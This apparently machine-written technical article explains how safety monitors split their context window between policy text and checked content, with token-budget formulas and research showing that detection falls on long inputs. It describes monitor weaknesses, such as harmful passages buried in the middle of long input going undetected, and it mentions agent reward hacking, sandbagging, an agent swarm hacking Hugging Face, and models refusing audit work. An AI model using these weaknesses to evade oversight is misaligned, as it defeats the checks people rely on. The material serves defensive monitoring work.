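# Dividing a Safety Monitor's Context Between Its Rules and the Content It Checks

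## What a safety monitor reads, and why its rules compete with the content

A safety monitor is an AI model that reads a piece of text and judges whether it breaks a set of rules. The text may be a question typed into a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, an uploaded document, or the record of an AI agent's work. Companies use monitors to check what goes into and comes out of their main models, and act on the verdicts by blocking a request, holding back an answer, or sending a case to a human reviewer. A model trained specifically for this job is called a guard model.

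A monitor's specification is the set of rules it applies. It can be a single sentence forbidding investment advice, or many pages of definitions, exceptions and examples. Some monitors learn their rules in training, while others receive them as text at every call (an in-prompt specification). In monitors of the second kind, the rules and the content share one input of limited size, so each added page of rules leaves one page less for the content. Accuracy can also fall well before the input is full.

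### Tokens, windows and the parts of a call

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or about 400 tokens a page. This is a rule of thumb for ordinary prose. Computer code and many languages other than English tend to need more tokens for the same amount of text.

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in during one call, meaning one request and its reply. The model's output usually counts toward the same window, because the model produces each new token from all the tokens before it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, one of the strongest public models, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output.

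A monitor's call has up to four parts: the specification, the content, the reasoning that the model writes before it decides, and the verdict. Fixed instructions about the task and the answer format surround them. In Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, a guard model from the chip maker NVIDIA, the policy, the user's prompt and the assistant's answer all go into one block of text. NVIDIA's default policy is a list of 22 categories, such as violence, malware and fraud, and takes little room. An operator can replace it with a custom one. NVIDIA's sample code sets aside 400 tokens of output when the model reasons first and 100 when it does not. It is easy to forget to leave room for reasoning, and because the verdict comes last, a reply that runs out of room ends without one.

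Other designs leave the reasoning out. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a guard model whose input consists of a fixed system message, an instruction about how strict to be, one yes-or-no question and the document. The model computes a raw score for the answer "yes" and another for "no", and a formula turns the pair into a number between 0 and 1:

s = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

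Content with a score s above 0.5 counts as a violation. If the raw scores are 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", s is 0.88 and the monitor flags the document. The verdict uses one output token.

### Three kinds of monitor

The monitors that need the least compute are small classifiers that learn their rules in training. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It checks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in third-party material, and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to override a model's safety features. It labels text "benign" or "malicious". Its context window is 512 tokens, a little over a page, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel.

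None of those 512 tokens contain policy text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people label thousands of examples under a written policy, and such classifiers infer the boundary from the labels without seeing the policy itself. The drawback is that the developer must retrain the classifier when the policy changes.

Guard models that read a policy at each call avoid the retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, in sizes of 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, takes a policy and a piece of content and returns its reasoning and a conclusion. Operators can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, depending on how long they can wait. NVIDIA's Nemotron model also reads a policy at each call, and its window of 128,000 tokens is 250 times that of Prompt Guard. However, OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples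 can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

Shieldstral also reads its rule at each call, but each call handles only one question. On a test with policy categories designed separately from those in its training data, Calvi and colleagues report an F1 score of 91.3%, against 94.1% for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. (F1 penalises both missed harm and false alarms.) Shieldstral has three billion parameters and skips the long reasoning, so it needs much less compute per question. This advantage shrinks as the number of questions grows, because an operator who wants separate answers on thirty rules has to make thirty calls, each of which processes the content again.

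Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, serve as monitors when the material is an agent's entire transcript. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, after a swarm of AI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI models to read the agents' transcripts, which numbered about 1,300 and were often millions of tokens long. A transcript of several million tokens does not fit even into GPT-6 Astra's context window. General-purpose models can also refuse the work, as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 both did when Hall and Thompson tried them as auditors of agent logs.

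Operators often combine these monitors. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, then passes that content to Safety Reasoner, the internal tool that gpt-oss-safeguard is based on. Safety Reasoner takes more compute to run, so it reads only what the classifiers select, but this means that content they miss never reaches it.

### The window, the usable length and the bill

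The context length on a model's data sheet is its hard window, the most text the software accepts. If the input is longer, the call fails or the text gets cut short.

A monitor's usable length is the input length up to which it still meets its required accuracy, and an operator can find it only by measuring. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid harmful passages in harmless text of increasing length and tested 15 guardrail configurations on it. One of them, listed as NemotronReasoning-4B and apparently NVIDIA's model, caught 77% of the harmful items in inputs of about 250 words, 60% at 1,000 words and 15% at 32,000 words. In English, 32,000 words is more than 40,000 tokens, about a third of the model's context window. For an operator who needs to catch 70% of harmful items, the model's usable length on this test is between 250 and 1,000 words.

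The weakness also appears in other designs. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examines a method that judges text by its nearest neighbours among stored examples. On a content-harm test, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.742 on inputs of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 on inputs of more than 1,000. AUROC is the probability that a harmful item gets a higher score than a harmless one, and guessing yields 0.5.

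The remaining limit is how much expense and delay the operator will accept. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* costs $0.03 per million tokens on Groq's servers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* costs $8 per million input tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* costs $10, a rate that doubles for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. Reading a 40,000-token document once therefore costs about a tenth of a cent with the small classifier and 40 cents with GPT-6 Astra. Reading a 900,000-token transcript once with GPT-6 Astra costs $18 for input alone.

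Delay matters most when a user is waiting. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner while the conversation continues and intervenes if the model detects something unsafe. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

A long specification makes all of these limits harder to work within. A specification of 4,000 tokens, about ten pages, fills nearly half of an 8,192-token window. It fills only about 3% of a 128,000-token window, but it still lengthens the input, and the monitor has to find the decisive clause (the rule, or part of a rule, that settles the case) among all the others. Chen and colleagues padded their inputs with Wikipedia passages rather than rules, so the accuracy losses they measured can't be assumed to apply to a long policy.

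At a million checks a day, a 4,000-token specification adds four billion input tokens, which cost $40,000 a day at GPT-6 Astra's standard rate. The provider can cache text that recurs from call to call by storing its processed form. This lowers the rate to $1 per million tokens and the daily cost to about $4,000, but the cached rules still take up the same amount of the context window.

### Counting misses and false alarms

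Two rates describe how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The table gives invented but plausible counts for a service that handles 100,000 messages a day, of which one in a thousand is harmful.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
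| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 1,998 out of 99,900, or 2%. But only 90 of the 2,088 messages that the monitor flags are harmful, about one in 23. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each flag needs about 70 hours to review one day's flags.

The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. On a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages, the same monitor would raise 92 flags, 90 of them correct. Better recall would barely help, because even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful messages in a day's traffic, fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.2% would leave about 200 false alarms a day, and nearly a third of the flags would then be correct.

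An operator can usually trade one rate against the other. Lowering Shieldstral's threshold from 0.5, for instance, would catch more harm but also flag more harmless text. Hall and Thompson found the same trade-off when they tested frontier models on agent transcripts that human reviewers had labelled. At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on the scoring of its task, and around 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Catching more of the remaining cases brought more false alarms. Hall and Thompson consider the models extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but unsuited to settings where nearly every instance must be caught. A 5% rate means 65 false alarms among 1,300 harmless transcripts, which a small team can read, but almost 5,000 a day at the traffic shown in the table.

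Neither recall nor the false positive rate is very informative on its own, especially for long inputs. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, NemotronReasoning-4B's recall collapsed while its false positive rate improved from about 11% to 1%. An operator who tracked only complaints about wrongly blocked content would have thought the monitor was improving.

### A 40,000-token document and an 8,192-token monitor

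Suppose an operator runs an assistant that summarises documents, and a guard model must check each document first. The guard model has a context window of 8,192 tokens and receives its policy as text with every call. A user uploads a report of 40,000 tokens, about 100 pages. A single 200-token paragraph somewhere in the report, 0.5% of its length, may break the policy.

Even without the operator's rules, the document is nearly five times the size of the context window. If the surrounding software cuts the input to fit, the guard model returns an ordinary-looking verdict based only on the opening pages, with no sign that it didn't read most of the document.

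A guard model with a 128,000-token window could fit both the policy and the whole report. But 40,000 tokens is about 30,000 words, close to the length at which NemotronReasoning-4B caught 15% of the harmful items.

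## Calculating how much content fits beside the rules

The guard model with the 8,192-token window has to read the 40,000-token report in pieces. The number of pieces and the compute needed to read them depend heavily on how long the rules are. An operator can calculate both before building anything.

### The budget for one call

Let W be the context window, S the specification and R the reserve, meaning the tokens kept free for the model's reasoning and verdict. The room left for content is

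C = W − S − R

The specification length, S, should include everything repeated in each call, so it covers the fixed instructions as well as the rules. With a window of 8,192 tokens, an S of 500 and a reserve of 512, the space left for content, C, is 7,180 tokens, or about 18 pages.

The right reserve depends on how much the monitor writes. The model in *Shieldstral* answers with a single token, so R is 1. NVIDIA allows 400 tokens for reasoning and verdict, which is few for a reasoning model, but it trained its guard model on one-sentence explanations to make it faster. A model that reasons at length can need thousands of tokens.

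### The budget for several calls

If the content's length L is no greater than C, one call is enough, and it reads S + L tokens. Longer content needs splitting, and neighbouring pieces should overlap by o tokens so that a boundary doesn't cut a harmful passage in two. An overlap of 200 tokens is just enough for the offending paragraph in the report, because any passage of up to 200 tokens then appears whole in at least one piece.

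The first call covers C tokens of content. Each later call repeats o tokens and covers C − o new ones, so N calls cover C + (N − 1) × (C − o) tokens. Setting this to at least L gives the number of calls:

N = (L − o) / (C − o), rounded up

The total number of tokens read is

T = N × S + L + (N − 1) × o

The three terms are the rules (once per call), the content (once) and the overlaps (one at each boundary). With a 500-token specification, N is 39,800 / 6,980, or 5.7, which rounds up to 6 calls. Over those calls, the monitor reads 3,000 tokens of rules, 40,000 of content and 1,000 of overlap, for a total of 44,000. The table shows the same calculation for longer specifications.

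| Specification (S) | Room for content (C) | Calls (N) | Tokens read (T) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 7,180 | 6 | 44,000 |
| 3,000 | 4,680 | 9 | 68,600 |
| 6,000 | 1,680 | 27 | 207,200 |
| 7,000 | 680 | 83 | 637,400 |

Lengthening the specification from 500 tokens to 3,000 adds three calls and increases the tokens read by about 56%. Doubling it to 6,000 triples both the number of calls and the total tokens read. The monitor then reads the same rules 27 times, which accounts for 162,000 of the 207,200 tokens.

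The workload rises this steeply because a full call always reads W − R tokens, here 7,680, however they are divided between rules and content, while longer rules reduce C − o, the distance each call advances through the document. The monitor therefore reads roughly (W − R) / (C − o) tokens for every token of the document. This ratio is 1.1 with the 500-token specification, 1.7 with 3,000, 5.2 with 6,000 and 16 with 7,000. Each extra token of rules reduces the denominator by one, which has little effect when the denominator is 6,980 but a large effect when it is 480. Adding 1,000 tokens to the 500-token specification requires one more call, while adding 1,000 to the 6,000-token specification requires 56 more. With 7,480 tokens of rules, C equals the overlap, and the monitor would never get past its first piece.

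T does not count the monitor's output. The monitor may write up to 13,824 tokens of reasoning and verdicts over 27 calls, compared with 3,072 over six. Each extra call also adds another chance of a false alarm.

A monitor that handles one question per call leaves more of the window for content but uses more tokens in total. Suppose the operator turns a long policy into thirty yes-or-no questions, and each question and its fixed instructions take 100 tokens. With the same window and a one-token verdict, each question needs six calls and 41,600 tokens. All thirty need 180 calls and about 1.25 million tokens, six times as many as the 6,000-token specification in the table needs. This may still be practical with a very small model.

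### A million-token monitor with a constitution

Some developers publish long documents about how their main models should behave, and an operator might want a monitor to apply one of them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) counted over 35,000 tokens in it, more than ten times as many as in the published system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5. Mor, Abend and colleagues report in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that it is 84 pages long, so the rule of thumb of 400 tokens a page works well here. Anthropic wrote the document mainly for Claude and uses it in training. Much of it explains how to weigh competing considerations, which is more than a monitor needs to check for one kind of violation.

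OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The February 2025 version ran to about 63 pages, or some 25,000 tokens at 400 a page. The latest version dates from October 29, 2026, when OpenAI announced a reorganisation around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version and found several new pages on the use of context, as well as some deletions. An operator who puts such a document in the prompt should recount S whenever the developer revises it.

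The 8,192-token guard model can't use Anthropic's constitution because the document is more than four times the size of its window. The constitution takes up little of GPT-6 Astra's 1,050,000-token window. Subtracting 35,000 tokens for the rules and the full output allowance of 128,000 as the reserve leaves a C of 887,000 tokens, enough to fit the 40,000-token report 22 times. The input for one call with the constitution and the report is 75,000 tokens and costs 75 cents, including 35 cents for the constitution.

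Even for much longer content, the constitution has little effect on the number of calls. If an agent's three-million-token transcript is split into chunks that overlap by 2,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra needs four calls to check it with the 35,000-token constitution, the same number as with a 500-token policy.

Cost is a tighter constraint, especially for short messages. Checking a 500-token chat message against the constitution means reading 35,500 tokens, about 99% of them rules. At a million checks a day, the rules alone would cost $350,000 a day at the standard rate, or about $35,000 with prompt caching.

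Using less of the window than the model allows can also save money. The four calls for the three-million-token transcript read 3,146,000 tokens, and the input costs about $63 because each prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens and is charged at the doubled rate. Keeping every prompt at or below 272,000 tokens takes 13 calls and reads 3,479,000 tokens, 11% more, but the input costs about $35.

The monitor's usable length may be an even tighter limit. *CorpusQA* (2026), a benchmark whose questions require analysis across large collections of documents, provides some evidence for this. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.19 with 128,000 tokens of material and 50.73 with a million, the best result at that length. This shows that a model can accept a million tokens and still use them badly, but the size of the drop is weak evidence about a current monitor because the model dates from 2025 and the task isn't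 moderation.

When the usable length is shorter than the window, the operator should use it in place of W in the formula. Suppose testing shows that a million-token monitor is reliable only up to 50,000 tokens in total, and that it needs a reserve of 2,000. With a 35,000-token constitution, C falls to 13,000. The 40,000-token report then takes four calls and 180,600 tokens, whereas a 500-token policy would allow a single call of 40,500. As in the small window, the long constitution leaves less room for content, so the report needs more calls. Rules may not reduce accuracy at the same rate as other text, but counting them in full is the cautious assumption until the operator has measured their effect.

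### Mistakes in counting tokens

The formulas depend on accurate token counts. An operator who takes C to be 7,180 words will send about 9,600 tokens, more than the whole window. An operator who mistakes characters for tokens will send pieces of only about 1,800 tokens each, so the report takes 23 calls instead of six. The overlap also shrinks to about 50 tokens, so a boundary can now cut the harmful paragraph in two.

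Many developers estimate instead, taking a token to be four characters or three quarters of a word. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, tested these estimates on ten tokenizers, the programs that convert text to tokens, and eight kinds of text. Between the most and least efficient tokenizers, the number of characters per token differed by roughly 20% to 50% for prose, code and web pages, and by 100% for numbers and emojis. The kind of text mattered even more. With most tokenizers, a token covered nearly ten times as many characters in essays or code as in emojis. Among ordinary English texts, a token covered about 25% more characters in essays than in technical papers.

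The rule of thumb of 0.75 words per token was no more accurate. The tokenizers of Claude and Gemini averaged well above 0.75 for the 5,000 most common English words, so the rule overestimates the token count. DeepSeek's and Mistral's averaged nearer 0.6 for the 10,000 most common words, so the rule underestimates the count there. For words drawn at random from a large English dictionary database, the range was 0.35 to 0.45. A policy full of chemical names or legal terms could therefore take up far more of the window than its word count suggests.

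A small error in the token estimate can break a tight budget. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a Cisco guide to firewall software has 717,993 characters and 193,217 tokens, or about 3.7 characters per token. The four-character rule would underestimate its length by only 7%. But if the operator of the small guard model cut such a manual into pieces of 28,720 characters, expecting 7,180 tokens in each, the pieces would average about 7,730 tokens. With 500 tokens of rules added, a typical piece would overrun the window before the model generated any output.

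Other languages can make the count even less accurate. Roberts and colleagues had the same essays translated into several languages and found large differences in characters per token, both between languages and between tokenizers for the same language. How common a language is on the web did not reliably predict its ratio. If a translation of the 40,000-token report came to 80,000 tokens, the guard model with 3,000 tokens of rules would need 18 calls instead of nine. An operator who serves several languages should count tokens separately for each one, using the monitor's own tokenizer.

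Two models with the same advertised window can therefore hold different amounts of text. *GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over long inputs, requires each prompt to stay within its length limit under three tokenizers. One set of prompts built to a limit of 200,000 tokens came to only about 189,000 under the GPT tokenizer. The limit covers the whole prompt, including the system prompt, the question, a reminder about the answer format and the chat template.

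A chat template consists of the markers that the software puts around each message to show who is speaking. Operators can easily forget it because it doesn't appear in the text they write. For GPT-5.6, *GraphNIAH* sets aside three tokens per message and three per prompt for the template, which is negligible. Fixed instructions can be much longer. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of coding agents, the system prompt and surrounding framework added about 1,100 tokens to every run.

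If the small guard model had the same overhead and the operator left it out of S, every full call would exceed the window by up to 1,100 tokens. Including the overhead in S keeps the calls within the window but requires more of them. Checking the report would take seven calls instead of six with 500 tokens of rules, and 105 instead of 27 with 6,000 tokens of rules.

It is safest to count tokens in the finished prompt. NVIDIA's sample code applies the chat template, converts the result to tokens and then measures its length. For a model on someone else's servers, the operator can use the input count the server returns, as the coding-agent study did.

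The value used for W can also be wrong. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026) lists Qwen3-32B's documented context window as 32,768 tokens by default and 131,072 only with an extension method called YaRN. An operator who budgets for the larger figure without enabling YaRN will overestimate W fourfold.

Reasoning that exceeds its reserve is harder to prevent, because its length varies with the content. The operator can record the length of the model's replies on realistic material and set R high enough for nearly all of them. But the risk of an overrun grows with the number of calls a document takes. If one reply in a hundred runs out of room, and the overruns are independent, the chance of at least one missing verdict is 6% for a document that takes six calls and 24% for one that takes 27.

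A larger reserve requires more calls, especially when the specification is long. Doubling R from 512 to 1,024 tokens raises the number of calls from six to seven with a 500-token specification, but from 27 to 42 with a 6,000-token one. Shortening the specification, or choosing a monitor that reasons less, may be a better use of the operator's time than enlarging the reserve.

### Limits in cloud moderation services

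Cloud services also limit request size, and an operator can reach that limit long before any model's window is full. In 2025, Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Content Safety listed a default limit of 10,000 characters per text request, or about 2,500 tokens of English prose. The running case's report, at roughly 160,000 characters, would take 18 requests with an overlap of 800 characters. The service's standard harm categories are built in, so they don't count toward the limit.

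Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails also limited the rules themselves. According to its 2025 documentation, an operator could define up to 30 "denied topics", each with a written definition of at most 200 characters in the basic tier or 1,000 in the higher one, plus five sample phrases of up to 100 characters each. With every field full in the higher tier, the rules come to 45,000 characters, or about 11,000 tokens. Each definition can be no longer than a couple of paragraphs, so a policy with many exceptions would need heavy cutting to fit.

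NVIDIA's hosted guard model has no separate limit for the rules, so the operator decides how to divide its context window. Providers often change their limits, so operators should check the current documentation before fixing the size of the pieces. If a limit is given in characters, the same formulas work with every length measured in characters. Services also differ in how they handle text above the limit, and an operator needs to know this before relying on a service's verdicts.

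## Measuring how detection falls as the input grows

The budget formulas require the monitor's usable length, which depends on how fast its recall falls as the input grows. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found that general-purpose models also get worse as their input grows, often unevenly, even on deliberately simple tasks such as copying out a series of repeated words.

### Fifteen guard configurations, from 256 to 32,768 words

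Chen and colleagues built a test for guard models from 17 existing safety benchmarks. They took short prompts and answers labeled harmful or harmless and padded each one with neutral text to reach one of eight lengths, doubling from 256 words to 32,768. The neutral text came from English Wikipedia, excluding any passage that a panel of guard models marked as unsafe. They placed each item at the start, at the end or at one of three points between. The test has 30,400 inputs, 17,600 of them harmful. A reliable guard model would give an item the same verdict at every length.

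The test covered 13 models in 15 configurations, because two models have both a strict and a loose setting. The table shows the recall of six configurations, and the average of all 15, at five of the input lengths.

| Recall (%) by input length in words | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.73 | 81.59 | 81.27 | 78.59 | 68.91 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.86 | 89.23 | 86.95 | 74.41 | 50.32 |
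| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.86 | 84.55 | 79.95 | 62.82 | 33.45 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.41 | 47.27 | 17.09 | 21.68 | 25.09 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.36 | 76.32 | 13.73 | 2.27 | 0.09 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.45 | 21.55 | 6.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 15 | 73.1 | 60.8 | 43.8 | 31.2 | 23.0 |

Average recall falls by about 50 points. WildGuard drops from 86.36% to almost nothing, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (the first row) loses only 15 points. At 256 words the two are less than three points apart, with WildGuard ahead, so an operator who compared them on short text would pick the worse one for long documents. Reasoning before answering doesn't explain the difference, because GuardReasoner-8B and NemotronReasoning-4B also reason but lose 44 and 63 points.

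On average, more than half of the loss, 29 of the 50 points, occurs by 4,096 words, or roughly 5,500 tokens. In the running case, the small guard model with 500 tokens of rules would read the report in pieces of 7,180 tokens, or about 5,400 words. If it behaved like the average guard in this test, it would catch fewer than half of the harmful passages, even though each piece fits its window.

The share of harmless items that the guards correctly let through changed by only 1.3 points on average, because increases in some configurations partly offset decreases in others. The share rose in 11 of the 15 configurations, as the guards drifted towards answering "safe" to everything. At 16,384 words and above, ShieldGemma passed every item, harmless or harmful. The share fell in the other four configurations, where the guards returned some replies that the software could not parse. Chen and colleagues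 counted each of these as an error.

The paper also says that recall falls monotonically across all 15 rows, but its table shows three exceptions. NemotronGuardV2's recall is lowest at 4,096 words, at 17.09%, and rises to 25.09% at 32,768. Two other guards recover slightly between the last two lengths. Recall never rises in the other 12 rows or in the average. A single measurement at a long length could therefore miss a worse result at a shorter one.

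Some of the worst scores come from inputs longer than the model's context window, which makes the headline figure somewhat worse but doesn't account for most of it. The longest inputs are about 44,000 tokens. ShieldGemma builds on Google's Gemma 2, which takes 8,192 tokens, and WildGuard builds on Mistral-7B-v0.3, which takes 32,768. The Qwen3Guard models may also have exceeded their limit if they kept the 32,768-token default common among Qwen3 models. But WildGuard and ShieldGemma had both collapsed by 4,096 words, well inside their windows. At 16,384 words, about 22,000 tokens, only ShieldGemma was over its limit, and the other 14 configurations had already lost 42 points on average.

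### Dilution and sheer length

Adding harmless text makes an input longer and also dilutes the harmful passage, meaning that the passage makes up a smaller share of the input. To separate the effects of length and dilution, Chen and colleagues made a control set of 8,800 inputs filled entirely with copies of the harmful passage, so that length increases without dilution.

Recall on the control set fell by 17.91 points, from 85.41% at 256 words to 67.50% at 32,768. With Wikipedia text as the filler, recall fell by 50.94 points, from 76.04% to 25.10% (these averages differ slightly from those in the table). Length without dilution therefore accounted for about a third of the drop.

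Detection also falls as the harmful passage's share of the Wikipedia-filled inputs shrinks. When the passage made up at least half of the input, the guards caught 73.7% of harmful prompts and 83.5% of harmful answers. When it made up less than 0.5%, they caught 31.7% and 33.6%. The offending paragraph in the running case is 0.5% of its report, at the edge of that lowest band.

The control changes more than the share of the input that is harmful. An input made entirely of copies also places harmful text at the beginning and end, where most guards detect it best, and gives the guard hundreds of chances to detect the same text. The difference between 18 and 51 points therefore includes the effects of position and repetition as well as share.

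*CORVUS* (2026), a paper on managing the context of coding agents, cites a finding by Du and colleagues that longer inputs can reduce performance even when the model retrieves the relevant information perfectly. The 17.91-point fall in the control is consistent with this, although inputs that overran the context window probably caused part of it. Splitting a long document should therefore improve recall mostly by raising the harmful passage's share of the input, and partly by shortening the input.

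### From attention to scores to verdict

Dilution has a fairly direct counterpart inside the model. When a language model processes a token, it assigns an attention weight to each token it can draw on, which controls how much that token contributes. These weights add up to 1, so extra text can gain attention only if other text loses some.

Chen and colleagues measured these weights in six guards at the last token of the input, the point from which a guard computes its verdict. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while attention on the filler rose. In the control set, where the filler was more of the same harmful text, attention on it did not fall.

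A three- to fivefold drop is small for an input that grew 128-fold. Attention heads, the parallel units of a model that each compute their own set of weights, partly explain this. The 5% of heads most focused on the harmful passage supplied 28% to 52% of all the attention it received, and the heads that singled it out did so at every length. Most of them already did something similar in the general-purpose models from which the guards were built, and guard training strengthened them.

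Each of these guards computes a raw score for "unsafe" and one for "safe", and the higher score decides the verdict. As the input grew, the lead of "unsafe" over "safe" on harmful items shrank in all six guards, and in several it often turned negative. Under the formula given earlier for Shieldstral, a lead of 2 corresponds to a score of 0.88 and a lead of −1 to 0.27, so a three-point drop in the lead can turn a confident detection into a miss.

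After Chen and colleagues statistically controlled for length, attention still correlated with scores (0.65) and scores still correlated with recall (0.83), where 1 is a perfect correlation. They note that this does not prove causation, so they also intervened directly.

On inputs of 8,192 words or more, hiding everything from the guards except the harmful passage and the fixed instructions raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. Replacing the harmful passage with an equal amount of random filler lowered recall to 24.0%. The improvement therefore came from isolating the passage, not just from shortening the input.

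The 24.0% is odd, because by then the guards were no longer receiving any harmful content. It suggests that some flags counted as detections on long inputs have little to do with the harmful passage, and that the 47.8% may overstate how well the guards detect it.

In a second intervention, multiplying attention on the harmful passage by eight in the most selective 5% of heads raised recall by 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads lowered recall slightly. The selective heads therefore contribute to detection, but their weaker attention explains only a modest part of the recall the guards lose as the input grows.

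An operator doesn't know in advance where a harmful passage is, so Chen and colleagues also tried a version that works without this information. It sharpens the weights in the selective heads so that the parts of the input already getting the most attention get even more. With settings chosen by input length, this raised the six guards' average F1 on harmful items from 64.86 to 76.41, but it also raised the false positive rate from 16.92% to 21.94%. Splitting the input gave larger gains, and the sharpening method can't be used with guards that run on someone else's servers because it requires access to the model's internals.

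### Loss in the middle

General-purpose models often underuse information in the middle of a long prompt, a result *CORVUS* credits to Liu and colleagues. Guard models have the same problem, and it grows with prompt length. Chen and colleagues found that, in harmful prompts of 256 words, recall was 6.67 points higher for passages at the two ends than for those at the three positions between them. At 16,384 words, the gap was 30.88 points.

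The gap in assistants' answers grew from almost nothing to 17.92 points. Only the beginning kept its advantage, and a passage at the very end of a long answer was detected about as poorly as one in the middle. Chen and colleagues connect this with the chat format, in which instructions tend to come at either end of a user's message, while the opening of an answer often shows whether the assistant has complied.

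At 32,768 words, recall for passages at the end of a prompt also fell, from 55.49% to 31.27%. Unparseable replies make the results at this length harder to interpret. Part of the drop may also come from prompts that exceeded the context window, because software that truncates an overlong input often removes the end.

Individual guards also differ widely. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, the gap in detection between harmful passages at the ends and those in the middle was 44 points for NemotronReasoning-4B and 38 for GuardReasoner-8B. The gaps for Gpt-oss-safeguard and PolyGuard were much smaller. An operator who tests only with the harmful passage at the start or the end will learn little about how well a guard detects harm in the rest of the document.

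### Frontier models on agent transcripts

The guards in these tests have between 4 billion and 20 billion parameters. Martin and Roger, in *Classifier Context Rot*, tested the much larger frontier models Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) and Gemini 3.1 (Google) as monitors of coding agents. These agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely included transcripts longer than 100,000.

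On a dataset of subtly dangerous actions, the three models missed the action 2 to 30 times more often when it followed 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than when it appeared alone. At those ratios, a monitor that misses 2% of dangerous actions in short transcripts would miss 4% to 60% in long ones. The inputs fit within the models' context windows. Willison noted in March 2026 that a one-million-token context window had become generally available for Opus 4.6.

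In the subtle cases, an agent maliciously disables a firewall, and the padding is unrelated harmless transcripts. In a separate test, each long real transcript contained a single, blatantly harmful command. None of the three models caught all of these commands at the longer length, although they did much better on the same commands in short transcripts.

Detection was again worst when the firewall transcript was in the middle of the input. With 500,000 tokens of harmless activity before it and 100,000 after, detection fell to 5% for a model that answered without extended reasoning. It fell far less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. More reasoning usually helped in the other tests too, but Opus 4.6 did not use all of a larger reasoning allowance, and a larger allowance did not help GPT-5.4 when all the padding came first. Reserving little context for reasoning is therefore often a mistake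 for a monitor that reads long transcripts. Reminders within the transcript and repeated checks during a session also recovered some of the loss.

The ratios need some care because Martin and Roger did not measure the rate of false alarms precisely. They adjusted the instructions for each model until fewer than 2% of clean transcripts raised an alarm, and the models answered only true or false. Comparing one model with itself at two lengths is therefore more reliable than comparing different models. Every harmful action took up only a short part of the transcript, so the tests don't cover harm that builds up over a whole session, which may be harder to detect. The tests also joined several unrelated transcripts together, which makes a less natural record than one long session.

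Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, and the ratios may not hold for them, so an operator should test the current ones.

### Why the average monitor is a poor guide

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) studied monitors that check whether a service has leaked one customer's data to another. A single record is often not enough to tell, because a leaked address looks like any other address. Xu therefore gave seven models a second run of the same request, with the other customer's data changed, and a rule for comparing the two runs. With these additions, the models averaged 90% on short exchanges, where guessing would score 50%.

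Xu then lengthened the sessions from 2 turns to 64. Average accuracy declined smoothly, but no individual model followed that curve. Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points and ended barely above chance. The other five stayed level or improved by as much as 9 points. Nothing in the short-session results distinguished the two models that later lost accuracy.

Xu's experiment used synthetic sessions and older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so operators can't use it to choose a current monitor. Its more durable finding is that the drop in detection on longer inputs varies by model, as the contrast between WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard also suggests.

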